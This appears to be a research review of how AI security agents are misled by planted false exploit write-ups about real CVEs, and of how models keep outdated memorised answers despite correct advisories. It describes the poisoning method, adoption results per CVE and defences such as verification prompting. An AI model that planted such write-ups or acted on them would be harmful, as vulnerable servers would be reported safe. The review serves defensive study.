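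The comparison between companies covers nine of the eleven challenges. GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted the false claim in all nine, and Claude did so in all five for which the paper lists a result. In four of the nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real flaw. In three it tried to use an entry point that didn't exist, and in two it identified the right kind of flaw but used a method that couldn't work. The 100% rates may partly reflect the choice of challenges, since these were selected results and some write-ups had failed elsewhere.

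In the end-to-end runs, the researchers added the false write-up to a copy of the corpus and withheld any correct write-ups that would have competed with it. The agent had to find the false write-up and then attempt the challenge with its tools. When the false write-up misled the agent, it had appeared at or near the top of the search results. In the failed cases, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it.

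In one challenge, dh-47, the false claim concerned how SQLite, a small database program, logs changes before applying them. The agent found the write-up, then found code in the challenge that contradicted it, and rejected the claim. In another, dh-75, the false claim concerned how glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, handles internet addresses written in hexadecimal. Nothing in the challenge's files contradicted the claim, and the agent adopted it.

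### Eleven real CVEs

The table shows what Opus 4.6 did with one false write-up for each CVE.

| CVE | Software | What the false claim was about | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-23897 | Jenkins | An invented function that cleans arguments | No |
| CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell) | Log4j | Java sandboxing of lookups | No |
| CVE-2022-22965 (Spring4Shell) | Spring | A guard on reflection | No |
| CVE-2025-49844 | Redis | A guard in the Lua garbage collector | No |
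| CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) | React Server Components | A check for forged requests in Next.js | Yes |
| CVE-2025-53770 | SharePoint | A guard on serialization | Yes |
| CVE-2025-68613 | n8n | Isolation inside the V8 JavaScript engine | Yes |
| CVE-2025-61882 | Oracle E-Business Suite | A component that authenticates requests | Yes |
| CVE-2025-59287 | WSUS, Microsoft's update server | A safe serialization manager | Yes |
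| CVE-2025-15467 | OpenSSL | Stack canary protection | Yes |
| CVE-2025-66516 | Apache Tika | A hardened XML parser | Yes |

All eleven claims seem to describe a protection in the software that would stop the attack. If an agent believed one of them, it would report a vulnerable server as safe, which is a more dangerous error than a wrong severity score.

Opus 4.6 rejected the claims about Jenkins, Log4Shell and Spring4Shell, which people had written about at length before the model's training ended. Of the other eight claims, which Park and colleagues class as post-cutoff, it adopted seven, all about how software behaves when it runs, and rejected the one about Redis. The paper reports each result as 0% or 100% without giving the number of runs, so any of these percentages may come from a single run. It also doesn't specify whether the agent received these write-ups directly or had to search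 for them.

An earlier model had adopted the Redis claim. Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of Redis's sandbox for Lua scripts. It is very unlikely to have learned this from the CVE record, because Redis announced the flaw on 3 October 2025 (Lakhani, *Security Advisory*, 2025) and the model's training data ends in August 2025 (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.6*). But the flaw had gone undiscovered for 13 years (InfoQ, *Redis Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered after 13 Years*, 2025), so the model had probably seen plenty of older text about Lua in Redis. A model with no memory of a CVE can therefore still know enough about the software to reject a false claim.

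Calling the SharePoint flaw "post-cutoff" is slightly imprecise. Anthropic says Opus 4.6's knowledge is reliable up to May 2025, and Microsoft disclosed the flaw in July 2025, after that date but before the training data ended. The model may have seen some early reports, but it still adopted the false claim.

### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by asking what an agent could use to refute a claim $c$. It has the material in front of it, such as source code and configuration files, which they call $S$. It also has its trained-in knowledge, $K$. Their "Verification Boundary" sorts claims into three levels:

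$$L(c;S,K)=\begin{cases}\text{Level 1} & \text{if } S \text{ is enough to confirm or refute } c\\ \text{Level 2} & \text{if } S \text{ is not enough, but } K \text{ is enough to judge } c\\ \text{Level 3} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Level 1 claims are "code-verifiable". The SQLite claim in the end-to-end run was a Level 1 claim because the challenge's code contradicted it. Agents almost never adopted such claims once they had looked at the relevant code.

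The Redis claim is at level 2, "knowledge-verifiable". The CVE description didn't show whether the claim was true, but Opus 4.6 knew enough about Lua in Redis to reject it, while the earlier model did not. A claim's level can therefore differ between models.

The glibc claim is at level 3, "runtime-dependent". Neither the files nor, apparently, the model's memory was enough to refute it. Park and colleagues found that agents adopted nearly all claims of this kind. They expect better models to move some claims from level 3 to level 2, since $K$ grows with training, but they expect others to stay at level 3 because a better model adds nothing to $S$.

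The scheme also accounts for "information monopoly", the paper's term for when a planted document is the only evidence on its point that the model can reach. Agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims when they had no other evidence, did so less often when they had some competing evidence, and never did so when they had strong competing evidence from code or memory. The paper gives no figures for the cases with some competing evidence, so we can't tell how much an agent needs to reject a false claim.

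"Runtime-dependent" is a misleading name for the third level, because a claim belongs there when the agent lacks evidence about it, whatever its subject. The false claim about Log4Shell also concerned the behaviour of a runtime, Java's, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, presumably from memory. Under the formula, that claim belongs at level 2.

In some cases, the agents probably could have obtained that evidence. An agent with a command line can find out how glibc handles a hexadecimal address by running a short program on a Linux machine, although the target might have a different version. Park and colleagues report that none of their agents checked an exact version or probed the running software. The agents could therefore have tested at least some of the claims that the paper places beyond their reach. This interpretation is more hopeful than the paper's own, because developers can instruct or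 train an agent to run a test.

### How far the levels explain the results

For the CVEs, Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly from the adoption they had observed, so the explanation is partly circular. Opus 4.6 rejected the Redis claim, so they placed the claim at level 2, and the adoption rate at level 3 stayed at 100%. If Opus 4.6 had adopted the claim, they would presumably have counted it as the eighth example of level 3.

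The SQLite claim raises a similar problem. All three models adopted it in the comparison between companies, but the agent in the end-to-end run rejected it because of the code, which makes it a level 1 claim. In the later test of a defence, it appears among the runtime-dependent challenges. The formula allows a claim to change level when $S$ changes, but the researchers also supplied the challenge's source material when they handed over the write-up. The level seems to depend on both whether the code is available and whether the agent looks at it.

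Park and colleagues could avoid the circularity by asking security experts to assign levels before any model sees the write-ups, so that the scheme's predictions could turn out to be wrong.

The number of CVEs is small, but the difference between old and new ones is probably not an accident. Opus 4.6 rejected four of eleven claims, and all three of the well-documented CVEs were among those four. If rejection had nothing to do with how well documented a CVE was, the probability of that would be

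$$\frac{\binom{8}{1}}{\binom{11}{4}}=\frac{8}{330}\approx 0.024$$

The rates themselves are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to nearly 100% for seven adoptions out of eight, and 0% to 71% for none out of three. Each CVE also had only one false claim, so the results could differ because the claim about SharePoint was more convincing than the one about Log4j.

A bigger obstacle is that the two groups of flaws differ in several ways. Jenkins, Log4Shell and Spring4Shell are famous, predate the training cutoff, and were covered heavily in the model's training data. The post-cutoff flaws were mostly new to the model, and for them Park and colleagues deliberately chose claims that the CVE description neither confirmed nor ruled out. Any of these differences could explain the result. Fame alone probably doesn't protect a model, since React2Shell became famous within days and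 Opus 4.6 still adopted the false claim about it.

The evidence doesn't include an old CVE that few people have written about, such as a 2019 flaw in a little-used WordPress plugin. Models seem to recall almost nothing about most such records. If Opus 4.6 adopted false claims about them as readily as about new flaws, the cause would be missing knowledge, and the training cutoff would be only one reason that knowledge is missing. The problem would then extend to most of the CVE list and wouldn't lessen as records aged.

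An experiment to separate these explanations would need four groups of CVEs, covering those with much and little written about them from both before and after the cutoff. Each CVE would get one false claim that the supplied code refutes and one that it doesn't, and the agent would see each claim both with and without a correct competing document. With 20 CVEs in each group, that gives 320 combinations per model, each run several times after a closed-book question about the claim. A matching set of true write-ups would show how often an agent rejects good information.

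Anyone with the write-ups could already run an easier check by giving them to Claude Opus 5 and counting how many it still adopts. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5, after all eight "post-cutoff" CVEs were published. Opus 5 is also a more capable model, so the test should include some flaws published after May 2026, which are new to both models. If Opus 5 rejected claims about the eight older CVEs but not about the newest flaws, memory would be the likely cause.

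### React2Shell's first thirty hours

Park and colleagues withheld correct write-ups where they needed to, which raises the question of whether an information monopoly ever occurs outside an experiment. React2Shell came close to producing one without any planned attack.

The makers of React and Next.js, two widely used tools for building websites, disclosed the flaw and released patches on 3 December 2025. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Supposed exploits soon appeared on GitHub. Baines (2025) reviewed them for the security company VulnCheck in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* and described the first wave as almost entirely useless code written by AI.

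Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a genuine exploit began to circulate after about 30 hours. On the afternoon of 4 December, Rapid7 confirmed in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that the exploit worked, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. By noon on 10 December, Baines and his team had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and blocked another 127.

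Many of the fakes worked only if a developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions. An administrator who tried one on an ordinary vulnerable server would see it fail and might conclude the server was safe. Davidson warned about such false negatives at the time and noted that publications and even some vulnerability aggregators had linked to the fakes. The fakes affected readers much as the planted write-ups in *Poisoned Playbooks* did, although most people who posted them were probably careless rather than malicious.

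This near-monopoly applied only to questions about how the attack worked or whether a particular server was vulnerable, for which an agent would have found mostly junk. An agent that only had to find a patched version could rely on the official advisories, which existed from the first day. The adoption results in *Poisoned Playbooks* concern the harder questions about attacks and exposure, and don't show that agents would also accept a false version number when the vendor's notice is beside it.

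The period when false write-ups were the only accounts of React2Shell was also short. Accurate accounts were easy to find by the time Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The model's result for that flaw applies to an agent working in the first day and a half, or one with a poor corpus, and less to an agent that can search the web today. For a flaw in a plugin with a few hundred users, nobody may ever publish a second account, and the false one could remain the only source for as long as its page stays online.

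### Why a false write-up persuades

During pilot rounds, Park and colleagues noticed that successful write-ups often read like a solver's own account and contained exact but invented figures. Above all, they made claims about outside software that the agent couldn't easily check. These are impressions from writing the documents. The researchers didn't remove one feature at a time, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from style.

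The earlier study *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined which features of real web pages were associated with convincing a model. A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style, and references or a confident tone had a neutral or slightly negative effect. A write-up about the exact challenge an agent is working on is about as relevant as a document can be, so relevance may explain much of its influence.

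The models in that experiment are now old. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and separated the features that Park and colleagues had combined. Its scenarios come from business and public health, so applying the results to exploits is an extrapolation.

In their experiment, a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gives its own estimate. One of the four, an analyst in the customer example, presents the estimate in one of six ways. For instance, the analyst may give only a number, describe a sound method with plausible statistics, or describe the same method with impossible statistics. One impossible version gives a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, although a margin that small would require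 a sample in the millions.

Pradhan and Goley calculate how far the analyst moved the model:

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's, and $c$ is the average of the other sources that take a side. A value of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one run, the others gave about 82% and the analyst gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's margin of error suspicious and then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives a value between 0.82 and 0.91.

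A sound description of a method gave the analyst a good deal of influence over the models. Adding plausible statistics increased that influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Describing a method from the wrong field in technical language had almost no effect, so jargon alone didn't persuade the models. They responded to text that read like competent analysis and mostly didn't check whether its numbers were possible.

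When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to review only the customer claim, it identified the impossible margin every time. In the chat, however, its written reasoning questioned the statistics in only 15.4% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley also studied the internal activity of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, then tested it on a different subject. With only the claim in the prompt, the classifier's average score was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. With four sources in the prompt, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models seem to represent the error when processing one claim but not when comparing several, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated signal.

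Something similar may happen to a security agent in the middle of a task. The agent might well give the right answer or run a test if asked directly how glibc treats a hexadecimal address, but it may never check this while working on a challenge with a competent-looking write-up. *Poisoned Playbooks* can't confirm this, because it doesn't report what the models said when asked about each claim on its own.

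### Verification prompting and its unmeasured cost

One remedy is verification prompting, which tells the agent to separate claims it can check against the available files from claims that depend on software it can't see. Park and colleagues tried this on five challenges, including the SQLite and glibc ones, in which the agent had adopted the false claim 100% of the time. Adoption fell to 0% in four of them and to about 0% in the fifth, glibc. The agent marked the claims as unverified and went back to the source code.

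This also shows that an agent can resist a level 3 claim without refuting it, as long as it doesn't treat the claim as settled. The Verification Boundary marks what an agent can disprove, but a short instruction was enough to stop that limit from determining which claims the agent acted on.

The five challenges were favourable cases, though, because the agent had the source code to fall back on. An outside tester normally doesn't have the source code for SharePoint, WSUS or Oracle E-Business Suite, which are commercial products. With these products, the agent could label a claim as unverified but would still not know whether the attack worked. The paper reports no results for verification prompting on the CVEs.

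A competition challenge also always has a solution, so a write-up that claims a protection makes the attack impossible must be wrong about something, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. On a real server, the claim may be true. Davidson reported that some hosting providers had added runtime protections against React2Shell and that, as far as he knew, many customers with vulnerable versions were safe as a result.

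The OpenSSL case is even closer. The false write-up concerned stack canaries, which are secret values that a program places in memory and checks later, so that it can stop if an overflow has overwritten them. The official description, reproduced in Oracle's *CVE-2025-15467*, says that whether an attacker can run code "depends on platform and toolchain mitigations", and stack canaries are one such mitigation. The planted claim may therefore have exaggerated a real protection. An agent that ignored every such claim would sometimes report a server as open to code execution when an attacker could only crash it.

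Park and colleagues didn't test verification prompting on true write-ups, so they can't say how many of those the agent would also have set aside. Pradhan and Goley did measure the equivalent effect in their workplace chats, by telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without that instruction.

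| Model | Impossible statistics, no instruction | Impossible statistics, told to verify | Valid statistics, no instruction | Valid statistics, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
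| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instruction made models sceptical of everything, which is right for most of the six. Sonnet 4.5 even lost slightly more trust in valid statistics than in impossible ones. But Opus 4.5 lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05, which looks like a real if imperfect ability to tell them apart. When the researchers instead listed the exact checks to make, GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference, with drops of 0.22 and 0.04. How much a verification prompt reduces trust in valid statistics probably depends a lot on the model.

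How much cost is acceptable depends on how many write-ups are false. Let $f$ be the share of false ones and $x$ the share of true ones that the prompt makes the agent reject. Suppose that the prompt stops every false write-up and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The prompt then helps only if

$$x<\frac{f}{1-f}$$

If 1% of the write-ups are false, rejecting suspect ones is worthwhile only if the agent rejects no more than about 1% of the true ones. If half are false, roughly the proportion of bad exploits that VulnCheck found for React2Shell, almost any amount of rejection is worthwhile. Missing a vulnerable server usually does more harm than an hour of needless testing, so the agent should be more cautious about rejecting write-ups. The same prompt could still be a good choice on the day of a disclosure and a poor one for a well-kept collection of older write-ups.

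### Comparing several sources

With multi-source retrieval, the agent compares several documents before acting on any of them. Park and colleagues found that this substantially reduced adoption of the false claims when the corpus also contained correct documents on the same point, but they don't give the size of the reduction. Retrieving more documents couldn't help when the corpus contained no correct ones. Multi-source retrieval therefore works best for flaws with a long public record, and Opus 4.6 already rejected the false claims about three of those.

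Agreement among documents can also mislead, as with the withdrawn Log4j claim that several databases still repeat. An attacker could create such agreement on purpose by publishing more than one false write-up. Park and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

They say the strongest practical defence is often to restrict the agent to established, trusted sources. The agent then loses access to new information when it needs it most. Trusted sources also make mistakes. Lakhani records that Redis corrected its advisory for CVE-2025-49844 twice in October 2025 because it had listed 7.22.2-12 and 7.22.2-14 as fixed versions when the fix was in 7.22.2-20.

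An official notice can also be incomplete. OpenSSL's advisory of 27 January 2026 described an overflow in the handling of one type of encrypted message. Two weeks later, a developer reported that a second type was also affected, according to the revised notice archived by Openwall (2026). A write-up that described the second type in early February would have been correct, but an agent limited to trusted sources would have missed it.

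When no document can settle the matter, Park and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent does instead of what it believes. If a plan depends mainly on one claim that the agent can't verify, the agent should treat the plan as provisional and look for more evidence or ask a person. The best way to check a claim that some protection blocks an attack is usually to try the attack on a test copy of the system. A successful attack disproves the claim, but a failed one is weaker evidence because the exploit itself may be fake.

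## Correct updates against outdated memory

An assistant can also receive a correct advisory and still recommend the version it learned in training. On general facts, models have made this error less often than they have accepted a wrong document over a correct memory. The error becomes more common when the correct document also mentions the old answer, as an advisory usually does when it withdraws an earlier fix. No published study appears to measure how often current models override corrected vulnerability advisories. The evidence comes from tests on general knowledge, Python code and medicine, plus one related experiment on vulnerable library versions.

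### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

In early experiments, models often kept their memorised answers, but those experiments paired correct memories with false documents. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. In one of their examples, a model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while a genuine passage gives the disease as cholera.

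The researchers asked each model questions from six public question sets without any retrieved text, and dropped every question it answered correctly. A separate classifier then removed questions where the model's answer didn't contradict a real passage containing the correct answer, for example because the model's answer was merely too broad. The researchers asked the remaining thousands of questions again, this time with the passage included. The table gives averages over the six question sets.

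| Model | Kept its wrong answer | Changed to the correct answer | Changed to another answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 80.6% | 15.9% |

The models rarely kept the wrong answer, although GPT-3.5 did so on 12% of TriviaQA questions. The last column overstates the models' errors. When Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's answers from that group, 42 were wrong only in format, 10 were also correct, and in another 13 the answer key was wrong.

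The way researchers mark answers can also inflate the figures in the first column. When they required the exact wording and didn't remove answers compatible with the passage, Llama2-7B seemed to keep its answer in 2.1% to 9.2% of cases, depending on the question set. With proper marking, the range was 0.4% to 3.4%.

These are close to best-case conditions. Every passage contained the correct answer, and for most of the question sets the prompt told the model to extract its answer directly from the passage. Kortukov and colleagues chose that wording from 30 candidates because it produced the most correct answers. A security assistant may get a passage that doesn't include the fixed version, or a prompt that doesn't say which source to prefer.

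### When the document repeats the old answer

In many of the failures, the passage contained both the right answer and the model's wrong one. For example, on a question about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model's answer from memory was Beyoncé, but the passage listed Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests.

The size of this effect follows from three of the reported figures. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.4% of cases. That answer appeared in 8.9% of all the passages, but in 59.8% of the passages where the model kept it. Let $R$ mean that the model kept its answer $a$, and let $c$ be the passage. Bayes' rule gives

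$$P(R\mid a\in c)=\frac{P(a\in c\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(a\in c)}=\frac{0.598\times 0.014}{0.089}\approx 0.094$$

The model kept its wrong answer about 9.4% of the time when the passage mentioned that answer and about 0.6% of the time when it didn't. The same pattern appeared in all six question sets and all the models. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the gap was 21.4 percentage points.

Kortukov and colleagues call this "parametric bias" and argue that the remembered answer interferes with reading. To test this, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, labelled "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of cases in which the model kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5% for Llama2-7B and from 1.7% to 3.3% for GPT-3.5.

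Memory may not explain the whole increase. The added name gives a model told to copy its answer from the prompt one more wrong name to copy, and Kortukov and colleagues didn't test a different wrong name for comparison. They also masked the wrong answer in the passages that contained it. This halved the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its answer on Natural Questions, but the share of correct answers didn't rise. Many of these passages were probably hard for the model to read even without masking.

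For advisories, the cause matters less than how often a page contains the model's own wrong answer. Kortukov and colleagues checked web pages that answer questions whose answers change over time. Depending on the model, its closed-book answer appeared on 23% to 33% of the pages, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that 10% to 21% of the pages contained the model's own wrong answer.

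The proportion should be much higher for corrected advisories, because a vendor that withdraws a fix has to name it. Otherwise, people who have already installed it won't know the notice applies to them. In its fuller notes on Log4Shell, Apache names both release 2.15.0 and the `formatMsgNoLookups` setting to explain why neither is enough.

### Facts that changed after the training cutoff

A model might handle such conflicts better if it checked whether the claim dates from after its training cutoff, whether facts of that kind change, and whether the new value is plausible. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) examines whether models reason this way. In its example, a model should accept a passage that says the baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets after the model's cutoff, because players change teams, but reject one that says he was born in Havana, because birthplaces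 don't change.

The experiment drew on Wikidata, a public database, for 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number that can't change. For each fact, a language model wrote one true and one false passage of three or four sentences. The false values were designed to be plausible, such as another team in the same league, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models judge plausibility.

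Wallat and colleagues tested eight open models and examined the written reasoning of the six that produce it. The standard prompt told the models to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to use it or their memory. A second prompt added the current date and the model's cutoff date, and a third also told the model to consider whether the answer changes over time. The table gives the results for the six reasoning models.

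| Model | Correct on changed facts with a true passage: standard prompt | With date and cutoff | Also told to consider change | Followed a false passage on an unchanging fact: standard prompt | Told to consider change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
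| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models followed false passages least often, but they were also among the worst at accepting true updates. DeepSeek's small model accepted almost everything, true or false. A model that seems robust in an attack study may therefore also resist genuine corrections.

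Wallat and colleagues also report how often the model's answer matched its closed-book answer. Some closed-book answers were already correct, so subtracting their share from the match rate gives a lower bound on wrong overrides. With the standard prompt, 19.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on changed facts matched its closed-book answers, and only 11.5% of its closed-book answers were correct. The model therefore kept a wrong answer despite a true passage in at least 7.6% of cases. With the third prompt, the lower bound falls to 1.3%.

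The paper concludes that thinking about change doesn't consistently improve accuracy. Prompting did make little difference for false passages about unchanging facts. But for true updates, four of the six models improved by about 5 to 20 points, and most of those four got much of that gain from the date and cutoff alone. A developer can easily add those two dates, and the results suggest it is worth trying. However, the fact that something can change is not grounds for rejecting a planted update to it.

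A separate language model judged the written reasoning in 1,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on changed facts. It found that GPT-OSS-120B recognised the fact as changeable in 90.9% of them and used that to reach its answer in 62.9%, but noticed a conflict with its memory in only 19.6%. For changed facts, these figures are more consistent with a failure to notice the conflict than with Wallat and colleagues' claim that larger models detect it but fail to act on it.

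Telling the models when the passage was written didn't clearly help either. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning used changeability in 20.2% of cases when the prompt dated the passage to 2025, compared with 28.1% when it gave no date. These figures cover only the model's written reasoning, so the effect on accuracy could differ. Even so, a recent date at the top of an advisory may not make a model treat it as an update.

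### Withdrawn functions in generated code

A coding assistant can override a correction by using the old function or version without saying so. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's Deprecated!* with three Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Each model first solved Python exercises. A program found the functions and operators in each solution, and the researchers then gave the model the same exercise with a notice that one of those functions or operators no longer existed. Some notices named a replacement, such as `new_` followed by the old function's name. The researchers counted the model as following its memory if its new solution still used the removed function or operator.

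All three models usually kept using the withdrawn item. The two larger models followed the notice more often than the smallest one. When the notice named a replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model often used both the old function and the new one. Similarly, an upgrade notice could result in the new Log4j version in one file and the old version in another.

The notices were invented, so the models' memory of Python was correct. Some prompts described an imaginary language "like Python" that lacked the function, where following the notice was clearly right, but others made false claims about the latest version of Python. The result therefore shows that a one-sentence notice has little influence on what these small models write. It doesn't show how often they override true notices. When the same models answered factual questions, their reliance on memory varied greatly. The 8-billion-parameter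 model answered from memory 99% of the time when given a one-sentence false claim about a capital city, but it followed 77% of such claims about Olympic winners.

Bae and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity at the first token of each answer, whether the model was drawing on its memory or the prompt. A classifier trained on factual questions and tested on code reached 80.65% accuracy in the best layer of the largest model. In most layers, accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the classifier look better than it would be in use.

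They then used the classifier to change the models' behaviour. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the average activity for prompts with a conflict, $\mathbf{v}$ the average for prompts without one, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ the direction that the classifier uses to separate the two sources. The steering vector is

$$\mathbf{s}=\big((\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})\cdot\boldsymbol{\theta}\big)\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert_2}$$

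Adding $\mathbf{s}$ while the model writes is meant to push it towards its memory, and subtracting $\mathbf{s}$ is meant to push it towards the prompt. On the two sets of coding exercises, subtracting $\mathbf{s}$ made the largest model follow the notice in 10.5% and 5.7% of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Adding $\mathbf{s}$ pushed it back to its memory in 26.1% and 20.0% of cases. The method is far from a usable safeguard because it corrects at most about one in ten wrong overrides, and it requires access to the model's internals.

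### Revised clinical guidelines

Official bodies revise clinical guidelines, as they do security advisories. In both cases the change may be a single number, and following the old version can harm people. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, built a test called DriftMedQA from 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. They wrote an "outdated" counterpart for each, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold from 6.5% to 7.0% or replacing one class of drug with another.

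A language model turned each version into 11 short patient cases, 4,290 in total. Each tested model had to endorse or reject the recommendation in each case. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations. It rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones, while Qwen2.5-72B rejected 27.8% and Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80%.

The researchers then gave the models text retrieved from the 195 current recommendations. The search found the right recommendation in 92% of cases, and all the models endorsed current advice more often. But Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B became worse at rejecting outdated advice. Of the recommendations where Llama-3-8B endorsed the current version, the outdated version or both, the share where it endorsed both rose from 45% without retrieval to 70% with it. Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a model can take retrieved text as support for outdated advice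 on the same subject if it overlooks a small difference between them. Combining retrieval with further training on the current recommendations lowered the share where Llama-3-8B endorsed both versions to 26%.

A model that endorses outdated advice in DriftMedQA may be agreeing with the question instead of relying on its memory, so the benchmark measures something slightly different from a wrong override. The researchers made up the outdated versions, which the models may never have learned, and presented the old advice in each case. Security assistants face the same problem, because an administrator is at least as likely to ask "We have upgraded to 2.15.0, are we covered?" as to ask for the right version.

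In an encouraging example from *LLM-Assisted Proactive Threat Intelligence for Automated Reasoning* (2025), researchers told a retrieval system that CVE-2024-3273, a flaw in some D-Link devices, was of low severity. When the search returned the record, the system corrected the claim and gave the score of 9.8. When the search returned nothing about the flaw, the system said it couldn't confirm the claim. One CVE isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the gap between "low" and 9.8 is much easier to notice than the gap between versions 2.15.0 and 2.16.0.

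### Vulnerable versions and current models

The closest test on vulnerability data with 2026 models concerns the library versions that models choose when they write code. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and checked every version in the answers against public vulnerability data. The models tended to choose releases 9 to 31 months older than their training cutoffs. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaws in the chosen versions had been public before the cutoff.

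The table shows the share of tasks in which three of the models chose at least one version with a known CVE.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid versions with known CVEs | Given a safe version for each library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |

Telling the models to be careful made almost no difference, but when the prompt gave a specific version number, they used it instead of their usual choice most of the time. This suggests that current models will generally use the version they are plainly told to use.

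The last column can't be read as a rate of wrong overrides, because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known CVEs, so the prompt itself listed a vulnerable one, and the models also added libraries that weren't on the list. Wang and colleagues supplied version numbers but no advisories, so the models saw no text describing an old fix that had been withdrawn.

An assistant with a search tool can also rely on an outdated memory because it never searches for the correction. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested this on eight frontier models, using deaths and changes of office that occurred after the models' cutoffs. Some requests were direct, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, which an agent only had to look up. Others were indirect, such as which veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. The researchers kept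 an indirect request only if the model named the person every time with search turned off.

At high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, accuracy with the models' own search tools was a median of 27.5 points lower. Most failures occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive. The gap was smaller for changes of office, at 15 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

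A request to add logging to a Java project is also indirect, since the user isn't asking whether a particular Log4j release is safe. If the result carries over, an assistant that correctly answers direct questions about a CVE could still write an outdated version into a build file. Phukan and colleagues didn't test software, though, and models may be more likely to check versions than to check whether someone has died.

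### A notice that withdraws 2.15.0

Suppose an administrator asks which Log4j release to install, and a search returns a notice that reads "2.15.0 is not sufficient; upgrade to a later version". The notice is invented and nobody has run this test, so its likely effects are inferences from the experiments above.

The only version number in the notice is 2.15.0, which is the wrong one. Kortukov and colleagues found that models more often wrongly kept their old answer when a passage mentioned it, but every passage in their study also contained the right answer. This notice doesn't, so a model that copies a version number from it can only copy 2.15.0. A current model will probably interpret "not sufficient" correctly, but it still has to get the replacement version from memory.

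| Fix the model has learned | Likely answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 2.15.0 again, or "a later version" with no number | Wrong override, or correct advice that is hard to act on |
| 2.16.0 | 2.16.0 | Obeys the notice but leaves known flaws |
| 2.17.1 | 2.17.1 | Correct, and consistent with the notice |

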